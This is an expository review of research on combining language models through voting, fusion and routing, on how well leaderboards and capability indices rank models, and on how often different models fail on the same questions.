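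Li and colleagues' paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but all the models in it date from 2024. The six models' scores in the AlpacaEval test also spanned 28 points, so a mixed panel had to include some very weak answers. Today's leading models are closer together, which makes mixing less harmful, and the 6.6-point gap may no longer hold.

Running a model more times doesn't help with every task. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested whether ten runs of a cheaper model could replace one run of a better one at predicting how venture projects would rank. Across four models, averaging ten runs barely improved the predictions. Averaging removes random errors, but not the systematic errors a model repeats in every run. The paper recommends spending the money on a more capable model.

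### Votes on exam questions

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a medical study from November 2026, gives the most detailed account of the drawbacks of voting. It tested twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six providers, on 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four medical benchmarks. Each model answered once, with randomness set to zero. The most common answer won, and ties went to the answer from the highest-scoring model in the vote.

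| System | Score | Cost (best model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Qwen 3.7 Plus) | 88.3% | 1 |
| Vote of all twelve | 88.0% | 10.2 |
| Vote of the six larger models | 89.0% | 8.1 |
| Best committee, chosen in hindsight (four models) | 89.4% | 3.1 |
| Best smaller model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 86.8% | 0.14 |
| Vote of the six smaller models | 85.1% | 2.2 |

The costs for the two groups of six are sums of the prices the researchers recorded. One specialised model, MedGemma 27B, accounts for a third of the total cost, so a pool without it would cost less.

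The vote of all twelve models got about nine fewer questions right than Qwen alone, a difference that chance could easily produce. To find the most that voting could achieve, Nananukul and Kejriwal tried every possible committee, and the best gained only 1.1 points. Among the smaller models, no committee beat DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the vote of all six cost about 15 times as much as that model alone.

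The vote of the six larger models is the best evidence for voting in this study, because choosing its members didn't require the test results. It got about 20 more questions right than Qwen, at eight times the cost. A stronger single model might do better for the same money. The pool didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, both available when the researchers ran the test in September. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest using several models in a router or a cascade instead.

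Bioengineering questions gave similar results. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 359 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.900. A vote of the top three models also scored 0.900, and votes of the top five and top seven each scored 0.911, or four more correct answers.

Ye and colleagues then tried every committee of three, five or seven models, about 138,000 in total. The best one had five members and scored 0.925, nine more correct answers than Gemini. One member is Qwen-3.5-0.8B, a tiny model that would not be picked for its own score. It may be right where stronger models are wrong, or it may have guessed well on a few of these questions. Part of the best committee's score is luck, because it was picked from so many. Ye and colleagues call 0.925 an upper bound on the benefit of voting, and they recommend choosing committees on one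 set of questions and testing them on another.

### Merging ranked lists of code

Programmers often copy code, so a fault in the original has to be repaired in every copy. *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses models to find these copies, including ones that were later edited. The models, which are far smaller than chatbots, turn each function in a program into a list of numbers, and software then ranks pairs of functions by how similar their numbers are. The researchers paired up nine models and tried twelve ways of merging two ranked lists.

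On two small collections of company code, each with fewer than 100 known copies, merged pairs of models did worse than the better model in each pair, finding on average 53.2% and 54.8% of the copies against 58.1% and 58.3%. The pairs were still significantly worse after the researchers dropped the poorest merging methods. On BigCloneBench, a public collection of 13 million lines of code, the three pairs that had done best on the company code beat their better members by 0.9 points on average.

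The largest gain came on a company's private code, where an engineer checked the first 1,390 candidates from each system. Of the best single model's candidates, 39.7% were real copies. Merging its list with that of a much weaker model, which had only 15.3% right alone, raised this to 46.9%, or about 100 more real copies. The voting calculation predicts the opposite. Merging can improve a ranked list because adding the two models' scores moves a candidate up when both scores are high, so the weaker model provides a second check without needing a majority.

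The merging method was critical. The two models score similarity on different scales, and averaging their raw scores cut the same pair's result to 11.4%. Running the models one after the other also nearly doubled the running time on BigCloneBench, from about an hour and a half to three hours. Chochlov and colleagues suggest that larger collections give two models more chances to complement each other. That is plausible, but the collections also differ in programming language and in how the researchers measured success.

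### Five forecasts on a fixed budget

The best evidence for mixing models at equal cost comes from forecasting. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked how to allocate five forecasts per question among models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions about future events from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, and averaged the models' probabilities. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model that the researchers had trained on forecasting.

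The best allocation used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where constant 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points. Grok was only third best alone, but its forecasts differed more from the others.

Aitchison and colleagues explain this with an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1994. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their forecasts around that average. Suppose one model gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the spread.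 The average forecast's squared error can therefore never be higher than the average for its members, but it can be higher than the best member's, which here is 0.01.

Neither the identity nor the experiment settles whether to use the best model alone. The researchers had drawn only three forecasts per question from each model, so they couldn't test an allocation of five from the best one. They also used the test questions to choose the best of 101 allocations, and they gave no margins of error.

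### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test gives a committee of models and the single best model the same budget, in money or computing time, and the same tools, including the same total number of web searches. The best model also gets repeated attempts and the same merging step, because otherwise a gain might come from the extra attempts rather than from using different models. Researchers choose the committee's members on one set of questions and score the committee on another.

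| Result | Equal budget | Best model also repeated | Members chosen on separate questions | Same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Self-MoA against mixes | Yes, in calls | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, vote of twelve | No, 10.2 times | No | No selection | Yes |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, best committee | No, 3.1 times | No | No | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues, best committee | No | No | No | Yes |
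| Chochlov and colleagues, BigCloneBench | No, about twice the time | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Aitchison and colleagues, five forecasts | Yes, in forecasts | Up to three times | No | Yes |

Repetition doesn't apply to the code study because its models turn the same code into the same numbers every time. Every other result fails at least one test, but some failures matter more than others. On the exam questions, the best committees had a bigger budget and the benefit of hindsight, while the best model had one attempt. Even with these advantages, the committees gained only 1.1 and 2.5 points, so the case against voting on multiple-choice questions is stronger than the table suggests.

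Self-MoA comes closest to passing. Its one failure, which partly favours the single model, is that Li and colleagues chose WizardLM-2 and the specialists by their scores on the same tests, and a user with a new task wouldn't have those scores. Fusion's test included a panel of two copies of the same model, but each copy did its own round of web searches, so the panel had two rounds and the single model had one.

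### Open-ended work

People who favour combining models reply that exam questions are a poor test of it, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. A research report can be right in some parts and incomplete in others, so a model that merges two reports can keep the best of each. The gains are larger on open-ended work. On AlpacaEval, the mixed panel beat its best member by 6.0 points, while the best medical committee gained 1.1. *Attention-MoA* (2026) describes a layered system in which models comment on one another's answers, and reports that it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval and two other open-ended tests.

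The same reply could be made to the medical study. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked the models 2,576 of their questions without the answer options, and the average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. That format left much more room for improvement, but they tested voting only on the multiple-choice version.

This is a good argument for merging answers, but it doesn't show that the answers should come from different models. WizardLM-2 gained 12.6 points when Self-MoA merged six of the model's own answers, twice what the mixed panel gained. Attention-MoA compares a system that makes many calls for each question with an ordinary model.

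*When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that the dispute between Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA can't be settled by comparing how many models each uses, because neither side varied how it combined answers. On this account, a varied panel helps only if the combining step is good enough at telling strong answers from weak ones. Otherwise, similar answers from one good model are safer. One of Li and colleagues' results fits this explanation. Their mathematics specialist scored 69.6% alone and 69.8% when it merged its own attempts, but only 68.4% when a general model that was weaker at mathematics did the merging.

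## Two views of what a leaderboard position shows

Spending the whole budget on the best single model only works for someone who knows which model that is, and most people have little more than a leaderboard to go by. One view is that a leaderboard is good enough, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The other view is that a ranking depends on which tasks its designers chose, and readers with different needs would want different rankings.

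### Models that do well on one test do well on others

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 for pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. A model's place on a mathematics test therefore predicts its place on a coding test nearly as well as its place on another mathematics test.

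Principal-component analysis is a way to measure how much of this agreement a single number could capture. Here are invented scores for six models on two tests:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Average | Coding minus maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 86 | 76 | 81 | +10 |
| Q | 74 | 84 | 79 | −10 |
| R | 63 | 57 | 60 | +6 |
| S | 47 | 53 | 50 | −6 |
| T | 26 | 34 | 30 | −8 |
| U | 24 | 16 | 20 | +8 |

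The analysis first finds the weighted sum of the scores that spreads the models out the most, called the first component. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining spread as possible, and continues until there are as many components as tests. In this table the two tests spread the models equally widely, so the first component amounts to a model's average score and the second to the gap between its two scores.

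The mean of all twelve scores is 53.3, and their squared distances from it add up to 6,471. If every model scored its own average on both tests, the total would be 6,271. The first component, each model's average, therefore explains 97% of the variation, and the gaps between coding and maths explain the other 3%.

Real scores give lower but still high figures. In an early analysis of 77 open models on eight benchmarks, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*) found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. Using models no stronger than GPT-3.5, they also accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on tests in which a model has to act over many steps.

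The pattern holds for newer models. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analyzed the scores Artificial Analysis listed on July 6, 2026, and found that one component explained 79% of the variation among 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort.) *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70% on different data.

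The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, in which the first component explains only about half of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's collection is more varied, with tests of video, spatial reasoning and operating a computer, whereas Zhu's analysis of twelve benchmarks leaves out the only one that uses images. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. The variety of tests and the estimated scores probably both affect the figure, and the effect of variety suggests that a shared factor looks stronger when the tests are similar.

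### Turning many scores into one

Capability indices, such as the Intelligence Index, apply this finding. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not suit every purpose, but is confident that no other metric gives a more useful overall comparison.

A fixed set of tests, like the nine in that index, is hard to keep up over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and new models stop taking them. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. The method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe, gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumes that

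expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope sets how fast scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the original GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, would score 31%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 79%. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper, but Epoch AI has full control of the index.

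On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number explained 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25 it explained 71%. Ho and colleagues also compared the index with an outside measure, the length of the tasks that models can finish, based on how long the tasks take a person. The index explained 85% of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. This is good evidence for the first view, because the combined score tracked an outside measure better than most of the benchmarks in it did.

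The variation that the index leaves out isn't all noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI found the same pattern in its second component, which is only slightly larger than random data would produce. This component gives positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, hence the "Claudiness" of the title, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

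Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why one component dominates. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability improves everything at once, and the "contingent" explanation is that developers improve many unrelated abilities together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters to someone with an unusual task. A high index predicts success on tasks nobody tested if the deep explanation is true, but only on the kinds of task developers worked on if the contingent one is. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

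### Other tasks, other winners

People who hold the second view start from the choice of tasks. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method can look superior because it happens to suit the benchmarks its field has adopted. To test this, they took about 55 models with scores on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and worked out which would have ranked first on only four of the tasks. The 70 possible sets of four produced six different winners, and nearly 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the top three. Many of the models were variations on one design, so their scores were probably close together, which makes first place easy to change.

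They also object to averaging because it favours well-rounded models. A model that is excellent at one task and poor at another gets a mediocre average, even though a user may need it only for the first task.

Anyone who builds an index has to make such choices. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of its tests, removed one and changed the weights to favour agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Four of the nine tests now carry 60% of the weight. These are reasonable decisions about what matters to most customers, but a translator or a novelist would make different ones.

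The details of a test can matter as much as its subject. Many benchmarks show the model a few worked examples before each question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different symbols as the separator between those examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, three small open models each had a gap of 18 to 29 percentage points between their best and worst results, and any of the three could be ranked first, depending on the symbol. These are extreme cases, since nobody running a leaderboard would look for the worst symbol. Artificial Analysis gives its models instructions without examples, so its index avoids this problem.

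*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) makes a different objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the tasks. It uses the economic idea of utility, the benefit a person gets from a product. Someone who uses a model benefits from every gain in accuracy, but also cares about the model's price, speed, handling of unusual inputs, and fairness to different groups of people. A leaderboard position reflects only accuracy, and changes only when one model overtakes another.

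Suppose a simple model scores 78% on some task, a better one 81%, and a very large one 92%. Many users would want a small, cheap model that scores 85%, but it would not top the leaderboard, so developers have little reason to build it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose that leaderboards publish size, speed and energy use, and let each user choose how much each measure counts in their own ranking. Artificial Analysis partly does this by reporting what it costs to run each model through its index, but the cost doesn't affect the model's rank.

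### Why rankings used to be more stable

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends rankings for an earlier period of AI research but doubts them for the present one. In the 2010s, researchers competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The order of models on ImageNet largely matched their order on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny images, and carried over well to many other collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of messy web images as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main designs of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The accuracy figures did not carry over, so Hardt sees the ranking as the useful product of a benchmark.

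Every model in the ImageNet tests had learned from the same training images, but language models learn from huge collections of web text. Nobody outside the company that trained a model knows how much of that text resembled the test, so a weaker model may score higher because its training data was closer to the test. Leaderboards now also combine many tasks into one ranking, which raises the same problems as combining votes into an election result.

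Zhang and Hardt (2024) develop this comparison in *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They draw on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on who else is running.

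A leaderboard that averages ranks can break this condition. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tasks and loses to it on a third, so X's average rank is 1.33 and Y's is 1.67. Two weak models then join the leaderboard. They finish behind both X and Y on the first two tasks but between them on the third, where X drops from second place to fourth. X's average rank is now 2 and Y's is still 1.67, so Y takes the lead, although neither model's answers have changed. Zhang and Hardt found that the rankings of existing benchmarks are highly unstable under such irrelevant changes, and that more varied tasks make the problem worse. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by averaging scores instead of ranks, and by freezing a model's Elo rating when the model enters the index.

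Unequal preparation may also explain some disagreements between benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that even benchmarks meant to measure similar skills rank models in contradictory ways. The rankings agreed better when they first gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark. Equal training helps a researcher who wants to know which model has the most potential. It is less useful to a customer who will use the model as sold, because that customer benefits from good preparation if it covers their tasks as well as the test.

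### How both views can be right

The six invented models fit both views. Q beats R on both tests, R beats S on both, and so on down to U. The bottom four stay in the same order, below P and Q, whatever weight an index gives to coding and maths. But P leads if coding counts for more than 40% of the index, and Q leads if it counts for less.

The 97% figure is almost no help in choosing between P and Q, because it comes mainly from the distance between strong models and weak ones. The same calculation for P and Q alone gives a total of 104, with 4 from the difference in their averages and 100 from the gaps between coding and maths. The first component's share therefore falls from 97% to 4%. A programmer who chose Q would lose 12 points, and a mathematician who chose P would lose 8. A router that sent coding to P and maths to Q would average 85, four points more than P alone. All of that gain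 comes from the small share of variation that the first component leaves out.

Real data show signs of the same effect. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will correlate strongly, because a model from 2019 ranks far below one from 2025 on almost any test. In Zhu's data, a model's release date alone explains about half of the variation in the shared factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time, the factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error is wide enough to include no fall at all. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly concludes that the dominant factor among open models appears to be a proxy for model size.

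Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated the first component separately for different periods. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The first group has eight models and the second has four, so the drop is weak evidence at most.

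The top of the Epoch Capabilities Index is also crowded. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Differences in how models perform on a particular task can easily matter more than a gap of that size. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on Artificial Analysis's index, but GPT-6 Astra led by 7 points on long documents. A lawyer choosing between them would learn more from the long-document result.

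Zhu's results support publishing both kinds of score. To see what a single number misses, Zhu predicted models' scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from their scores on the other eleven. An average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average only with the statistical methods that fitted best, and predicted worse with another family of methods. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, since that removes most of the effect of progress and leaves the differences between the models a buyer is choosing from.

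### How researchers use rankings they distrust

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, about how they choose models. They recruited the participants through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and seven relied heavily on trying models themselves. Seven knew that companies can tune their models to fixed benchmarks, but they still treated rankings as a weak first guess. One described a leaderboard as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space".

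The paper describes all eight participants as using leaderboards despite distrusting them, but its own counts suggest a weaker pattern. Five participants had barely heard of leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow down their options. All three researchers in language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the leading models, but those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

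The participants wanted roughly what Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed for leaderboards in 2020. Seven asked for costs, and five for separate scores by type of task. All eight preferred leaderboards on which people vote between two models' answers to those based on fixed tests, partly because the questions come from actual users, although five knew that votes can be manipulated. Eight people can't represent a profession, but it is sensible to use a ranking to draw up a shortlist and then test the shortlist on one's own work. In the invented table, P and Q would make the shortlist under any index, but the better choice between them depends on the user.

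### The facts that would decide

How far a reader should go beyond the shortlist depends on three things that correlations between benchmarks don't show. The first is whether the small gaps between leading models are larger than the noise in the scores. If P's two-point lead over Q would vanish on a second run, the index doesn't identify a winner, and even the 12-point lead in coding needs checking. The second is whether a benchmark has enough tasks, of enough different kinds, for the same model to win again on new ones. The third is whether a lead on a test carries over to paid work, where the tools and instructions differ.

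Epoch AI suggests measuring how far general capability reaches by giving models an unusual test that can't have been in their training data, then checking whether the results follow the shared factor. It says this is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

For someone deciding whether to combine models, the differences that an index averages away matter most. As in the ten-question example, a system can use those differences only if it can tell which model to trust. The strong shared factor in these studies is a reason to suspect that leading models also get many of the same questions wrong, but benchmark totals can't show whether they do.

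## Do models fail on the same questions?

Two models that each score 80% on a test may miss the same questions or entirely different ones, and finding out which requires a record of the questions each model got wrong.

### The most that choosing can gain

A router, vote or cascade returns an answer that some model in the pool gave, so it can't get a question right when every model gets it wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate. The oracle reaches this limit.

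If the best single model has accuracy *a*, the largest possible gain over it is

(1 − β) − *a* = (1 − *a*) − β

The most a router or vote can gain over the best model is the share of questions the best model misses, minus the share that every model misses. In the ten-question example, model A misses three questions, one of which every model misses, so a router or vote can add at most two correct answers. Anyone with a set of questions and their correct answers can calculate this limit before building a router.

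The limit doesn't apply to fusion, because the final model writes a new answer, which can combine the correct parts of two wrong ones, as in Sakana AI's example about the rules of a computer game. The limit does apply to a debate between models if it ends by picking one of the original answers, but not if the models revise their answers during it.

### Why error correlation doesn't settle it

Researchers often report error correlation, which describes models two at a time. The co-failure rate describes the whole pool at once, and pairs don't determine it. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two of them make errors independently, so that both are wrong on a quarter of the questions. Every pair then has an error correlation of zero. Three very different patterns fit this description:

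| Pattern of errors | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only even numbers of errors | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| Full independence | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 50% | 87.5% |
| Only odd numbers of errors | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

If the number of models that are wrong on a question is always even, exactly two are wrong on three-quarters of the questions. Those errors are spread evenly over the three possible pairs, so each pair fails together on a quarter of the questions, as required. If the number is always odd, a pair fails together only when all three models do, which also happens on a quarter of the questions.

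Each model scores 50% in every row and the pairwise correlations are the same, but the possible gain is 50, 37.5 or 25 points depending on the row. The vote's score falls as the oracle's rises. When errors come only in even numbers, at least one model is right on every question, but on three-quarters of questions the other two are wrong and outvote it. A low co-failure rate therefore helps only a system that can choose well among the models' answers.

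Real models are unlikely to err in such neat patterns, but a milder version is plausible. Suppose every model misses the same 2% of questions and errs independently on 10% of the rest. Each model then misses 11.8% of the questions, and any two have an error correlation of about 0.15, which seems too low to matter. Yet ten such models would all be wrong together on 2% of questions, whereas ten fully independent models with the same error rate would all be wrong together on fewer than one question in a billion.

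### What is known about shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, the figure was 42%. Chance would give 13% there, because most of the questions have ten options.

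Some of this agreement comes from models sharing a company or architecture. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 points more often, and two with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture, which makes combining models from the top of a leaderboard less useful. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

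Two models may rarely fail together and still choose the same wrong answer whenever they do, so this measure differs from the co-failure rate. Shared wrong answers mainly hurt voting. If two of five models are right and the other three give three different wrong answers, the right answer wins with two votes. If the three wrong models agree, the right answer loses three to two. Their agreement doesn't hurt a router, which can pick one of the two right models in either case. Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it inflated the scores of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

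The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The 20% doesn't measure mistakes, since models can agree because an applicant really is a poor match, but it does show that a large pool of models helps little when they rank applicants similarly.

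Models' forecasting errors are also strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events with known outcomes. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have a correlation of 1. Some of the events may also have been in the models' training data.

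### Choosing a committee whose mistakes differ

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out how far correlation limits a vote. Condorcet's calculation promises that errors vanish as the jury grows. Their model instead gives each question a difficulty that affects every member, plus separate luck for each one. For equally accurate models with accuracy α, and a correlation ρ between their underlying tendencies to err, the error rate of even an infinitely large committee can't fall below

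Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.55, the average the researchers measured on medical questions, the floor is 12.8%. In the earlier calculation, five independent models of the same accuracy already got down to 5.8%.

In this model, however, the co-failure rate falls towards zero as the pool grows, because each new member has an independent chance of getting the question right. The oracle's accuracy therefore approaches 100%, while the vote's stays below 87.2%.

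Turkmen and colleagues also proved that when errors are independent, the best committee of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model from another company may add more. Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers give the most information about the correct answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. They estimate this from questions with known answers.

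One test of choosing models for information used 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. In one run, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas choosing by accuracy put four OpenAI models first. The committee of five chosen for information was wrong 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong 16.9% of the time in that run. The five most accurate models therefore did no better than GPT-5-chat alone, and the five chosen for information did about half a point better but needed five times as many calls.

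A rival rule that only rewarded accuracy and penalised similar answers was wrong more often, about 17.3% of the time, because it picked weak models such as LLaMA-3.1-8B, which was right 66% of the time. On MMLU, six models chosen for the information in their answers were wrong 14.1% of the time, but using all thirteen raised that to 17.1%. The system has to learn which answer each pattern of votes indicates. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 examples to learn from.

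*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looks for varied committees without using any test questions. Tieman and Markou collected 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended chat prompts, then measured how much space a compression program saves by compressing two models' replies together. If the replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 600 together, their distance is (600 − 400) / 500 = 0.4. The distance is near 0 for replies with much structure in common and near 1 for unrelated ones. They then shuffled each reply's bytes to estimate how much of the distance reply length and the mix of characters would produce anyway, and removed that part.

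Pairs with a larger remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Under majority vote, committees of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable committees, and slightly more correct ones. A committee answers only when at least three members agree, so some of the avoided errors became unanswered questions. This comparison is with other committees, not with the best single model.

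### Seventeen questions that every model missed

In June 2026, Josef Chen measured how often a whole pool of models fails on the same question, which Kim and colleagues' pairs can't show. This was the study whose answer-reading program mis-scored long replies. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, priced from $0.03 to $30 per million output tokens. On 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, every model got the same 17 wrong, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. The best model scored 83.6%, so choosing the right model for each question could add at most 11.2 points.

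The pairwise correlations in Chen's data predicted that all the models would fail together on only 2.3% of the questions. They failed together more often than that, which Chen interpreted as a shared blind spot that pairwise statistics can't detect. He found similar failures on a harder set of maths problems and in competitive programming. He also asked science questions from GPQA-Diamond with and without their answer options. The models had no shared failures with the options, but had them on 10 of 79 questions without the options, so he concluded that open-ended questions make models fail together.

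In September, Chen published a correction on the study's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). An audit had traced the failures on all 17 maths questions to evaluation errors. Sixteen were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the other was an answer that had been cut off.

| Test | Missed by every model, June | After the audit |
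|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond without options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| GPQA-Diamond with options | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

The programming failures disappeared once the grader accepted every valid output for problems that have several. Most of the ten GPQA questions made no sense without their answer options, so Chen kept only the 54 GPQA questions that made sense without them. A panel of five judge models graded the answers, and under the panel's usual rule the models never all failed the same question. If an answer counts as correct only when all five judges accept it, every model fails four of the 54. Independent raters thought the one remaining MMLU-Pro question was ambiguous.

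Chen's mathematics is still correct after the audit. Pairwise correlations can't determine the co-failure rate, as the three-model table shows, and the limit of 1 − β holds. But the audit invalidates his main evidence for shared blind spots and the conclusion about open-ended questions. A faulty reference answer has the same effect on the statistics as a question that every model gets wrong, like the 2% in the earlier example. The statistics can show that every model failed, but someone has to read the questions to find out whether they were hard or badly graded.

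Faults like these are common. Stanford AI Lab cites earlier research that found errors in up to 5% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. If no model could match the reference answers to 5% of a test's questions, any pool of models would appear to have a co-failure rate of at least 5%. Experts who re-graded physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorted apparent failures into three kinds. Model errors belong in a co-failure rate, but grader errors (rejecting a correct answer) and benchmark errors (such as a wrong reference solution or a missing assumption) do not.

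*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, among more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models missed. On one of them every model chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. This can happen when a hard question has a tempting wrong option or when the answer key is wrong, and these questions have never been audited for answer-key mistakes.

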